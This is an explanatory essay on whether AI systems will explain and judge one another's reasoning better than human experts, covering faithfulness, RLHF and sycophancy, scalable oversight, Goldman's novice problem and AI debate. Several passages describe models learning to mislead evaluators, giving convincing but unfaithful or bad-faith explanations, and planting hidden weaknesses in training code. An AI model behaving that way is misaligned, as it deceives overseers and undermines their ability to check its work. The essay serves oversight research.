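# Whether AI systems will explain and judge each other's reasoning better than human experts

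## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, including computer code. Its developers do not write rules for what it should do in each case, so they cannot look up its reasons afterwards. If we need to know why an AI system turned down a loan application or rewrote a piece of software, someone has to work out an explanation and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Human specialists have usually done both. Human review is already under strain in software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite reports from the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and find that reviewers in leading open-source AI projects comment less per line as the volume of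 code grows.

Some researchers conclude that AI systems will have to take over both jobs as they overtake the specialists. In full, the view contains four predictions:

1. AI systems will explain the reasoning of AI systems better than human experts can.
2. AI systems will also evaluate that reasoning better, which means deciding whether it, or the work that came out of it, is sound.
3. Experts' explanations will therefore be unreliable.
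4. Even when an expert's explanation is right, it will fail to persuade the people who have to decide.

Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. AI systems could give better explanations without experts being unreliable. A club chess player explains a grandmaster's move less well than another grandmaster would, but is often still right about why it wins a bishop. AI systems could also explain better without judging better, since people can often check a solution they could not have found. Whether a true explanation persuades depends on the audience as well as the expert, and experts with sound arguments failed to convince people before AI systems existed. AI adds a rival account that may be better written than the expert's. The claims cannot all hold in their strongest form. If expert explanations were always wrong, there would be no true ones to disbelieve,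 so "unreliable" has to mean wrong often enough that nobody should act on an expert's word without some other check.

The claim has no single author, but the closest to a founding text is the 2018 proposal for debate, a contest in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers. In its summary, OpenAI argues that an AI agent's behaviour may be too complex for a human to understand, and suggests that an AI system point out the flaws while the human listens, much as a jury listens to expert witnesses. OpenAI's argument is about judging and includes no prediction that human experts will explain badly. The doubts about explanations come from interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. The worry about persuasion comes from research on how developers train models and from experiments that set AI persuaders against human ones.

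### Three kinds of explanation

In an *expert explanation*, a human specialist infers a cause from a system's output, logs and test results. A *self-explanation* comes from the system itself. It may be an answer to a question about why the system did something, or the chain of thought, which is the working that many models write out before they answer. A self-explanation is *faithful* if it reports the reasoning that produced the answer, which is not guaranteed. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

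A third way to get an explanation is interpretability, in which researchers derive it from the model's internals. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, for example, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal activity on answers that agreed with a user's stated opinion with its activity on answers that did not. They took the difference as a "direction" that represents flattery, then pushed the activity along it and against it to see whether the model would flatter more in the first case and less in the second. An expert's essay or a model's self-explanation can be well written without having faced such a test.

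When one AI system explains another, its account is an outsider's reading like the expert's, unless it has access to the other system's internals.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that an explanation does not have to report the process behind a conclusion, because explanations in science and policy do not claim to record anyone's thinking, and human scientists cannot reliably observe their own reasoning either. It holds that the important thing is evidence and argument that a community can examine, and that teams of AI systems can supply those. This is a good argument for finished work, because a proof can be checked without knowing how anyone found it. It is weaker for a system that will keep acting, because people want to know what the system will do next, and a justification written afterwards may not help them predict that.

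### Reliable and persuasive

An explanation is *reliable* if it accurately describes what produced the system's behaviour and predicts what the system will do next. It is *persuasive* if it changes what its audience believes, whether or not it is true. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations, which describe the model as faithfully as they can, from persuasive ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines persuasiveness as being convincing whether or not the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

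An invented case shows how the two differ. A bank has an AI system rewrite its payment program, which is several hundred thousand lines long. The old program checked a log before sending each payment, so that a customer who pressed the button twice paid only once. The new program leaves out this check. An engineer at the bank concludes that the system removed the check because it slowed down the tests used to score the system's work, and those tests never send the same payment twice. If she is right, the program is unsafe, and other safeguards that no test covers have probably gone too. A second AI system, which the bank uses as a reviewer, says the first removed the check because the new database rejects duplicates itself, which made the check redundant. If that is right, the program is safe. The bank's directors have to choose between the two explanations, but they cannot read the code.

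If the engineer is right and the directors believe her, her account is both reliable and persuasive, and they hold back the launch. But the reviewer may win them over, because her report runs to forty pages and hedges where she is unsure, while the reviewer answers each point within a minute in clean prose. In that case her account is reliable but unpersuasive, the reviewer's is persuasive but unreliable, and some customers pay twice. If the directors instead reject the reviewer's false account, it is neither reliable nor persuasive, and the bank loses little more than the time spent reading it. If the database does reject duplicates, the engineer's account is the false one, and persuading the directors would lead the bank to shelve a sound program. An account from a human or a machine can fall into any of these categories.

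An account that is persuasive but unreliable does the most harm. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a court that receives a computer's prediction of whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation that the court takes to be the program's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation, the paper says, "may be the worst-case scenario". At the bank, a true warning that everyone ignores can lead to the same launch, but it stays on file, and someone may reread it when the first customer complains. A false reassurance that everyone accepts ends the inquiry, and the directors will probably rely on the same reasoning when they approve the next module. When a true reassurance fails to persuade, the result is usually delay.

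Asking people whether an explanation helped them does not reveal which kind they have. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever a model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would show nothing true about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in assessing faithfulness, since people who understood the model would not need the explanation. That seems too strict when people have a partial understanding. The two explanations in the bank example predict different results, so someone could send a test payment twice and see whether the database rejects the second. Their paper also describes a more general test of this type, in which people see only the input and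 the explanation and have to predict the model's decision. It treats perfect faithfulness as unattainable and calls for assessing faithfulness by degree. Reliability is also best treated as a matter of degree.

Persuasiveness is useful, because a true explanation that changes nobody's mind protects no customers. But it is only loosely related to understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants, which found that jargon can sometimes make an explanation more satisfying but harder to understand. The engineer's technical language may therefore help her persuade the directors for reasons unrelated to whether she is right.

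### Why training can reward what looks right

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then learns from selected examples of instructions with good responses. Next, developers train it on human preferences, often by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two responses to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score responses. A wider gap between two scores means a more confident prediction of which response a rater would pick. The developers then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly. Some add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, where the reward does not depend on human approval.

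*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in this process. The first is what the developers want, such as a correct answer, which may take several experts with unlimited time to establish. The second is what a rater approves in a few minutes. The third is the reward model's imitation of that rater, and only this one directly shapes the language model during training. The three stay close together as long as raters can check the work. When they can't, a wrong answer that looks right gets as much reward as a right one, and a right answer that looks odd gets less. For example, a rater with ten minutes to check the payment program would see tidy code that passes its tests.

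*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) studies the same incentive in a formal model with two competing systems. One has the relevant information, while the other lacks it but can produce a plausible response. Each gains only when the evaluator selects it. The evaluator knows a little about the answer but still cannot always detect the made-up response. This incentive affects explanations at least as much as answers, because a rater can tell whether an explanation convinces her but generally cannot tell whether it is faithful. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the emphasis on plausibility over faithfulness in language models' explanations to the way developers train the models.

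How far the incentive shapes real models is much less certain. Wen and colleagues gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to judge a model's answers about long passages. After the model was trained against a general reward model, the evaluators accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%, while its correctness barely changed. A later re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), found serious faults in the set-up. The training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model was never given the passage. The re-examination reran one setting with those faults fixed and a newer model, but without human evaluators, and found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

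The rerun gives little support to the idea that the original result accidentally showed what happens when a judge cannot check the work. When the shortened passages were used again, this time with the newer model, accuracy fell to around chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. The ICLR Blogposts piece does accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and says this has happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' reactions.

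Models also pick up pleasing habits outside preference training. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs, at each training stage of three openly documented models. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Flattery is only one way of looking right, so the result doesn't rule out the incentive to look right, but it does give good grounds for not blaming the raters alone.

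### Judges, the capability gap and three positions

The *judge* is the person or weaker model that decides which answer or argument to accept; at the bank, it is the board. The *capability gap* is the difference in skill between the system being judged and the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites Engels and colleagues, who model the probability of successful oversight as a function of this gap. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

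Bodkin and colleagues quote two older definitions, one about making good use of limited human attention and the other about supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The difference matters because a judge may fail for lack of time well before failing for lack of skill. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to happen, and cite an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do so, and that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without that power.

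On the public record, developers have begun delegating oversight to AI before adopting the methods designed to make this safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may therefore struggle to verify the oversight. Yet Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using the published scalable oversight methods in production, though laboratories may use them without saying so.

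Some researchers want AI systems to explain and criticise one another's reasoning in front of a weaker human judge. Their two main proposals are debate and recursive reward modelling, which trains AI systems to help people evaluate the next, more capable system and then repeats the step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes recursive reward modelling as handing parts of the human's judgement to learned evaluators. Both proposals still leave the final judgement to a person, and OpenAI concedes in its summary of debate that people might be poor judges, either because they are biased or because even the simplest disputed fact is too hard for them.

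Others hold that people can keep checking for themselves if they are selective about what they check. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) accepts that reviewers cannot judge every change to a program, and proposes that they instead judge the decisions and contracts that the changes must satisfy, which are far fewer. The bank's directors, who cannot assess the code, can still insist on a rule that no customer pays twice for one order. Bodkin and colleagues would go further and require the responsible staff to explain their work to independent auditors without AI help. If the staff failed, development of that work would stop.

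The remaining position is to trust neither the expert nor the AI system. The expert may not understand the work, and the system may have learned to sound right. Tests of faithfulness don't easily settle the matter because they rely on indirect measures, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that the results of these measures can vary between tasks and models. Directors who took this view would not base the launch decision on either account. They would keep the old payment program running until they had evidence that did not depend on believing anyone's explanation.

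## The case that AI systems will explain and judge better than experts

Most proponents of this view work, or used to work, at companies that build AI systems. None of the texts discussed here contains the whole argument, but together they provide five premises for it.

1. AI systems will become more capable than the best human specialists. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, see no "fundamental blockers" that would hold AI at the human level.
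2. Beyond some point, people without help cannot tell the systems' good work from their bad work. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the announcement of a new research team, says that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".
3. An AI system of similar ability can find the reasons behind another system's work, and the flaws in it, and put them in terms that a person can follow. Shah and colleagues call this the key idea of their approach.
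4. Judging a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and a false argument is easier to expose than to keep up. The central claim of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".
5. The result has to convince other people. OpenAI's announcement says in a footnote that solving the problem includes giving evidence and arguments that persuade other researchers.

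The first four premises are empirical. One is a forecast that AI will overtake specialists, and the other three could hold in law but fail in chemistry. Irving and colleagues call their central claim an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting. The premise about convincing people is a requirement, so no experiment could refute it. None of these authors predicts that an expert with a true explanation will fail to persuade people. That prediction would need a separate argument about how people choose whom to believe.

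The size of the gap between AI systems and their human overseers is also uncertain. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of the online essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to OpenAI's announcement, compares future overseers to "first graders trying to supervise people with multiple doctorates". If that comparison is right, people would understand only what the systems disclosed to them. The case for AI explainers depends on a smaller gap, because a first grader could not follow a dispute between people with doctorates even with a good explainer on each side.

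Human weakness alone also doesn't show that AI systems must do the explaining. OpenAI's *Weak to strong generalization* explores an alternative, training a strong model on a weak supervisor's flawed judgements in the hope that it learns what the supervisor meant. GPT-4, trained on the judgements of a GPT-2-level model, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. If this method kept working, people might not need to understand the strong system's reasons. Shah and colleagues prefer to improve the supervision because they are more hopeful about that than about understanding how models generalise.

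### Amplified oversight as a plan

Google DeepMind has turned the argument into a plan called *amplified oversight*. Shah and colleagues say a person's verdict on an AI system's work should be as good as if she understood all the reasons the system produced it and could reflect on the decision without limit. No one can meet that standard alone, so the plan uses additional AI systems to help.

One example is a contract of several thousand pages that an AI system has drafted. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wants. A second system, trained to find flaws in contracts, can point to a few lines, and a person can quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose. This works well when the second system finds something, but if it finds nothing, the lawyer has to decide how much confidence that result justifies in the contract.

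Shah and colleagues argue that asking a system to explain itself is not enough, because it might give "convincing, but bad-faith explanations". They focus mostly on debate, where a second system gains by exposing the first. They also expect people to stay involved in training and monitoring, but they do not specify how, and they call the whole approach a research agenda. OpenAI set a deadline for its version. In its announcement, it promised a fifth of its computing power at the time, over four years, to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability that would help align later systems (that is, make them do what people intend). According to *What is superalignment?*, the company disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left.

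Researchers can test such a plan before AI surpasses the experts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) use a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed and called "sandwiching". They choose a task at which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work from the model without help from the specialists, who only mark the results at the end. In a simplified first trial, which used answer keys instead of specialists, people who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored higher than the assistant alone and higher than they did without it.

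Bowman and colleagues hope to develop methods reliable enough to work without specialists, even when AI systems outperform the best of them. At that point specialists could no longer grade the results, so confidence in the methods would have to carry over from easier tasks.

### Why an expert's explanation falls behind

The most obvious problem for human experts is the volume of material. A firm can split a 4,000-page contract among forty lawyers, but the lawyer who reads page 30 will not notice that it contradicts page 3,900. An AI system that can take in the whole contract has an advantage here even if it is no smarter than the lawyers.

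Time also limits human experts, and more money does not always make their work faster. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research, which would leave people very little time to notice a new problem and react. An expert who needs three weeks to work out why a system failed may finish after the developer has replaced the system.

Human experts may also lack the concepts needed to understand an AI system's reasoning. Shah and colleagues say that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has an intuitive grasp of proteins far beyond any human's. Irving and colleagues say that nobody can judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, without being roughly as strong a player. A Go teacher who had to explain such a move would use the ideas she has, and might give a reason that is excellent by human standards but played no part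 in the program's choice.

Even an expert with enough time and all the right concepts has to shorten what she knows, which makes her explanation less accurate. Suppose a lender's model weighs 1,000 facts about each applicant, and each fact moves the score by one point. If 520 facts count against an applicant and 480 count for him, the model turns him down by 40 points. A specialist explains the refusal by naming five of the 520. Her explanation is true, but she could have explained an approval equally well with five of the 480, and her five facts don't show how the model will treat the next applicant. A list of all 1,000 would be accurate, but no one could keep it in mind.

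Irving and colleagues have a partial answer. They picture the reason for a conclusion as a tree of points and counterpoints, too large to show to anyone, and argue that one path through it is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents choose the path. This improves on a summary because a summary leaves out whatever its author thinks unimportant, and an opponent will attack the omissions. In the loan case, an opponent could challenge the count, but it would be much harder to settle whether a particular fact deserves its point if the only ground is a correlation across millions of past loans. Shah and colleagues accept that some reasons may be impossible to put into words, and say that oversight should take them into account, but don't say how.

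AI explainers clearly have an advantage over human ones when there is a lot of reasoning to explain or little time to explain it. When the reasoning uses concepts that people lack, AI explainers have an advantage only if they can translate those concepts for us. They have much less of an advantage in balancing accuracy against intelligibility, because they also have to shorten their explanations for people.

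### Is checking easier than producing?

None of this would help if people could not tell a good explanation from a bad one even with assistance. The case therefore depends heavily on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team, defends this idea at length. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he calls it a very general principle and expects it to hold for alignment research.

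Formal mathematics is the clearest example in favour of this view. Finding a proof can take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a simple program can check every step. We could therefore accept proofs from an AI system far better than any mathematician without having to trust the system.

Leike extends the principle to ordinary research, but less convincingly. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours to write by his estimate and about 12 hours to review, yet in an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Chance could account for much of that agreement, since two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also does not show that either committee was right. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*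 makes the more modest claim that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, which seems safer.

The principle may fail for code that might contain a trap, because reviewers cannot safely run it to see what happens. Leike suggests that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. For example, a malicious system could plant a weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code.

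Unlike formal proofs, most programs do not contain all the evidence needed to check them. One bad input shows that a program is unsafe, but a program that handles one input safely may still fail on others. At the bank, sending a test payment twice would not show whether the new program has lost other safeguards.

The incentive to look right can make checking harder still. A reader commenting in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that, because of this incentive, evaluating work is not really easier than producing it. Leike concedes that deceptive work may be a lot harder to evaluate than honest work, though he thinks evaluating it might still be easier than producing it. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he maintains that evaluation is the easier task in academic research but admits that we don't really know how well the proposed oversight methods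 work.

Without this premise, AI systems might still explain and judge better than experts, but no person could tell when they did, and developers could not reliably reward them for it. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling would work badly on tasks where the premise fails. He adds that human researchers would also struggle, because someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince others, who would be unable to tell whether the solution was any good.

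This is very close to the prediction that experts will fail to persuade even when they are right, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. If people can easily check explanations, they can recognise an expert's true account, so she ought to persuade them. She may well fail when checking is hard, but then people cannot check the AI systems' judgements either. The predictions fit together best when people can check an explanation only with a machine's help. Even then, the expert could use a machine to help make her own case.

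### Goldman's novice and the two experts

The bank's directors face a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes in *Experts* (Goldman, 2001). He asks how a novice can be justified in believing one of two experts who disagree when she can't rely on her own opinion of the subject. He lists five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Goldman doesn't discuss AI, but his list is useful for examining cases where one of the two experts is an AI system with the better record.

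The novice usually cannot assess the arguments directly, so Goldman suggests that she watch how the dispute goes. If one expert answers every point and the other does not, the first probably knows more. He puts less trust in speed and smoothness, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A language model can produce a fluent reply to any objection, even when no good one exists, so the directors learn little even from an unbroken run of answers. Goldman also cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Preference training resembles such a market, because it rewards models for sounding right to raters.

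How appropriately novices trust an AI can depend on what they see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence.

Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reach their views independently. Suppose the directors start at even odds that the program is safe, and each adviser would call it safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. One adviser's approval raises the probability that it is safe to 80%, and a second, independent approval raises it to 94%. If the second adviser merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 80%, and it would stay there even if a thousand advisers did the same. Coady, in *When experts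 disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Still, copies of one AI model are about as close to blind followers as real advisers can be.

Different models' errors overlap too. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two leading models, against 0.41 between the errors of people and models. A panel of five AI reviewers is therefore probably worth less than five independent opinions. Human experts also learn from one another, as Goldman points out, so their agreement should also count for less than it would if they had judged independently.

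Credentials favour the human expert. Her degree or licence shows that established experts recognise her methods and her knowledge of the basics. An AI system may have test scores, but those count as part of its track record, not as credentials. However, certifiers judge candidates partly by whether they agree with them. If a system knows more than its certifiers, they may mark it down for correct answers they disagree with. Credentials could then lead the directors to trust the weaker adviser.

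Interests are easier to discover in people than in AI systems. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The directors can ask who pays the engineer and whether her job depends on the old program. They can also ask who sells the AI reviewer, but they will find it much harder to learn what its training rewarded, or whether similar training gave it the same blind spots as the system under review. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for a novice to detect, and similar training could produce such a bias across AI systems.

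That leaves the track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens on the day. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. The AI system has the better record by assumption, though that record covers only questions whose answers later became plain. The directors will find out whether the new database rejects duplicate payments, but they may never find out why the first system removed the check. A good record on predictions therefore does not show that the reviewer is good at giving reasons.

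People who reason well can also reject a true explanation because the person giving it has a worse record. Suppose the AI reviewer is right 90% of the time and the engineer 80%, their errors are independent, and the question has only two possible answers. When they disagree, the reviewer is right 69% of the time. Directors with no other evidence should therefore side with the reviewer every time, and they will reject the engineer in the 31% of disagreements where she is right.

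Real disagreements can be closer than that. In Shi and colleagues' tests, when only one side got an item right, it was the committee of three people 45% of the time and the AI model 55% of the time. Those people were crowdworkers rather than experts, and the researchers had picked tasks on which models make mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found fewer chances for people to correct the AI. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all items, compared with 12.7% in Shi and colleagues' tests.

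In Goldman's account, a novice mostly judges the experts rather than the subject itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts this with trying to settle the issue for oneself, which Goldman and his successors consider extremely unpromising because the experts know so much more. Amplified oversight is an attempt to make the second approach work. If the client sees the few faulty lines of the contract and can understand them without the rest, she no longer has to decide which adviser to trust.

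### Two ways for a true account to lose

An expert who is right may get a fair hearing and still lose because someone else argues better, as the engineer might lose to the reviewer. The directors may also give the engineer's report little weight before reading it, because they know the reviewer has a better record or suspect that the engineer is protecting her job.

These failures need different remedies. Clearer writing, more time or an AI assistant of her own might help an engineer who is losing the argument, but would do little for one whose report the directors barely read. An experiment could separate the two failures by hiding who wrote each account. The better arguer would still have an advantage, but readers could no longer discount an account because of its author.

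More careful directors might still apply the discount, because it may be fair given the two records but wrong about this program. The engineer needs evidence that does not depend on her reputation, such as a test payment that the directors can see go through twice.

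## How debate between AI systems is meant to work

A test payment can help the engineer only if someone thinks of sending it. Debate is a way to find the decisive check when nobody knows in advance what it is. Each AI system gains by steering the argument towards the detail that will show the other is wrong, and the judge then has to check only that detail.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues set out the game in five steps:

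1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true thing.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

Alice and Bob are normally two copies of one model, which learns by playing against itself, as the best Go programs do. Equal strength matters because a much stronger Alice might win with false claims that Bob can't refute. A reward model can learn to predict most verdicts, so a person doesn't have to judge every game. Once training is over, the system can stop after the second step and answer without debating, because training should have taught it which answers survive an argument.

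"Lying" here means defending a false answer, regardless of the system's internal state. Nobody assigns Alice or Bob a side, so both can tell the truth. The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is correct, telling the truth is also the way to win.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the claim with a photograph that the debaters can see and the judge cannot. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and Bob says that it shows a dog. Alice then says that a small rectangle in the photograph contains the cat's green eye. Bob needs another explanation for the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each false statement has to fit everything else in the picture, and Bob soon runs out of statements that do. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge, which is enough to settle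 the dispute once it has narrowed to a single spot.

### One line of argument for the whole tree

Another of their examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, she gives up and Bob wins.

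The judge hears almost none of the full case for Bali, which would cover beaches, prices, February temperatures and every other destination in the world. But she can still learn something about the whole case, because Alice wanted to win and would have used a stronger objection if she had one. If Alice's best objection fails, her others would probably have failed too. Similarly, an amateur who can't judge individual moves in Go can watch one game between two professionals and have a fair idea of which is the better player.

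Debate works only under rules that would be strange in conversation. A debater who changes her mind loses. If Alice is defending Alaska against Bali and switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also loses if one of her statements is refuted, even if everything else she said was sound. Without that rule, a liar could hide one false statement among ten true ones and leave the judge to weigh them all. Irving and colleagues worry that judges may find the rule unintuitive and keep believing a moving argument after the debater who made it has said something misleading elsewhere.

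The inference also depends on how capable the debaters are. If Alice has never heard of a travel warning for Bali, the judge can't infer from her silence that there isn't one.

### From P to PSPACE

To estimate how much a weak judge could decide in this way, Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that must finish in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the formulas, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

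| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The judge says yes unaided | H(q) | P |
| One | Alice has a statement that makes the judge say yes | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that makes the judge say yes whatever Bob replies | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice has an opening from which she can win whatever Bob does | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

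P contains the problems that the judge can solve alone, and it corresponds to training a model to copy human answers. NP contains the problems whose solutions the judge can check once someone supplies them, as with a formal proof, and it corresponds to training on human ratings. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation runs. Perfect play in Go is an example, if the game has a limit on the number of moves. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE contains much harder problems than NP, though nobody has proved it.

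Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debate gives the right answer. They call the comparison with human judges an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Still, the theorem shows that a weak judge need not be what limits debate. It does not show whether people judge as reliably as the judge in the proof, or whether real debaters can play well enough.

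### Counting primes

As an example of this narrowing, suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob names the half with the false count. She then divides that count in the same way.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice divides it | What Bob names |
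|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 up to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 1 from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the one before, then checks whether 15 is prime. Because 15 is 3 times 5, Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but if her total is false and the halves add up to it, at least one half must be false too. If she had said six from the start, Bob would have had no false half to name.

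Doubling the range adds only one round. To count the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, the debaters need 100 rounds, and the judge still tests a single number. But Bob has to know in every round which half's count is false, and in the early rounds that means knowing how many primes there are among roughly 10³⁰ numbers. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can know this. No real AI system will have unlimited computing power, and later work on debate has mostly studied debaters whose computing power is limited.

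### The 2018 image experiment

The only experiment with measured results in the 2018 paper used images of handwritten digits and involved no people. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two programs had access to the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, which then chose between the two digits. The programs could not misreport a pixel, but the one that named the wrong digit could pick pixels that gave a false impression.

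The judge recognised 59.4% of the digits when it saw six pixels chosen at random, and picked the honest debater's answer for 88.9% when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. The test was strict because the liar got to try all nine wrong digits on each image, and Irving and colleagues counted the image as lost if any attempt succeeded.

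Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit at the start. When any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The lies that worked were mostly about eights and nines. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show the judge a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

This early experiment shows that a judge who sees very little can be helped by opposing programs that choose which evidence to reveal. The programs did not have to learn to debate, because they searched through possible moves with full access to the judge. They also did not use language, which can allow a debater to be vague.

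### When the truth has the advantage

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modelled games like this one mathematically. In their model, the world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Alice and Bob each reveal one feature per round. They cannot misreport a feature, because the judge could check. The judge correctly updates her beliefs on what she learns but has patience for only a fixed number of rounds.

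If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate leads to the correct answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without help from the other. With even one more feature, the error on a scale from 0 to 1 can reach 1 in the worst case and average ½, the same average as answering "fifty-fifty" to every yes-or-no question.

Suppose the bank's program is safe only if it has all six of a set of safeguards, the directors think each one has a 50% chance of being there, and the debate has five rounds. An honest debater can show them five safeguards, but the directors will still think the sixth has a 50% chance of being there, and the opponent only has to talk about something else. On other questions, the judge can't tell which answer is more likely until the last fact arrives. If several people may each have flipped a light switch, a judge who knows what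 all but one of them did still has no idea whether the light is on. A debater who is losing can also stall by raising unlikely problems that each take a round to explain away.

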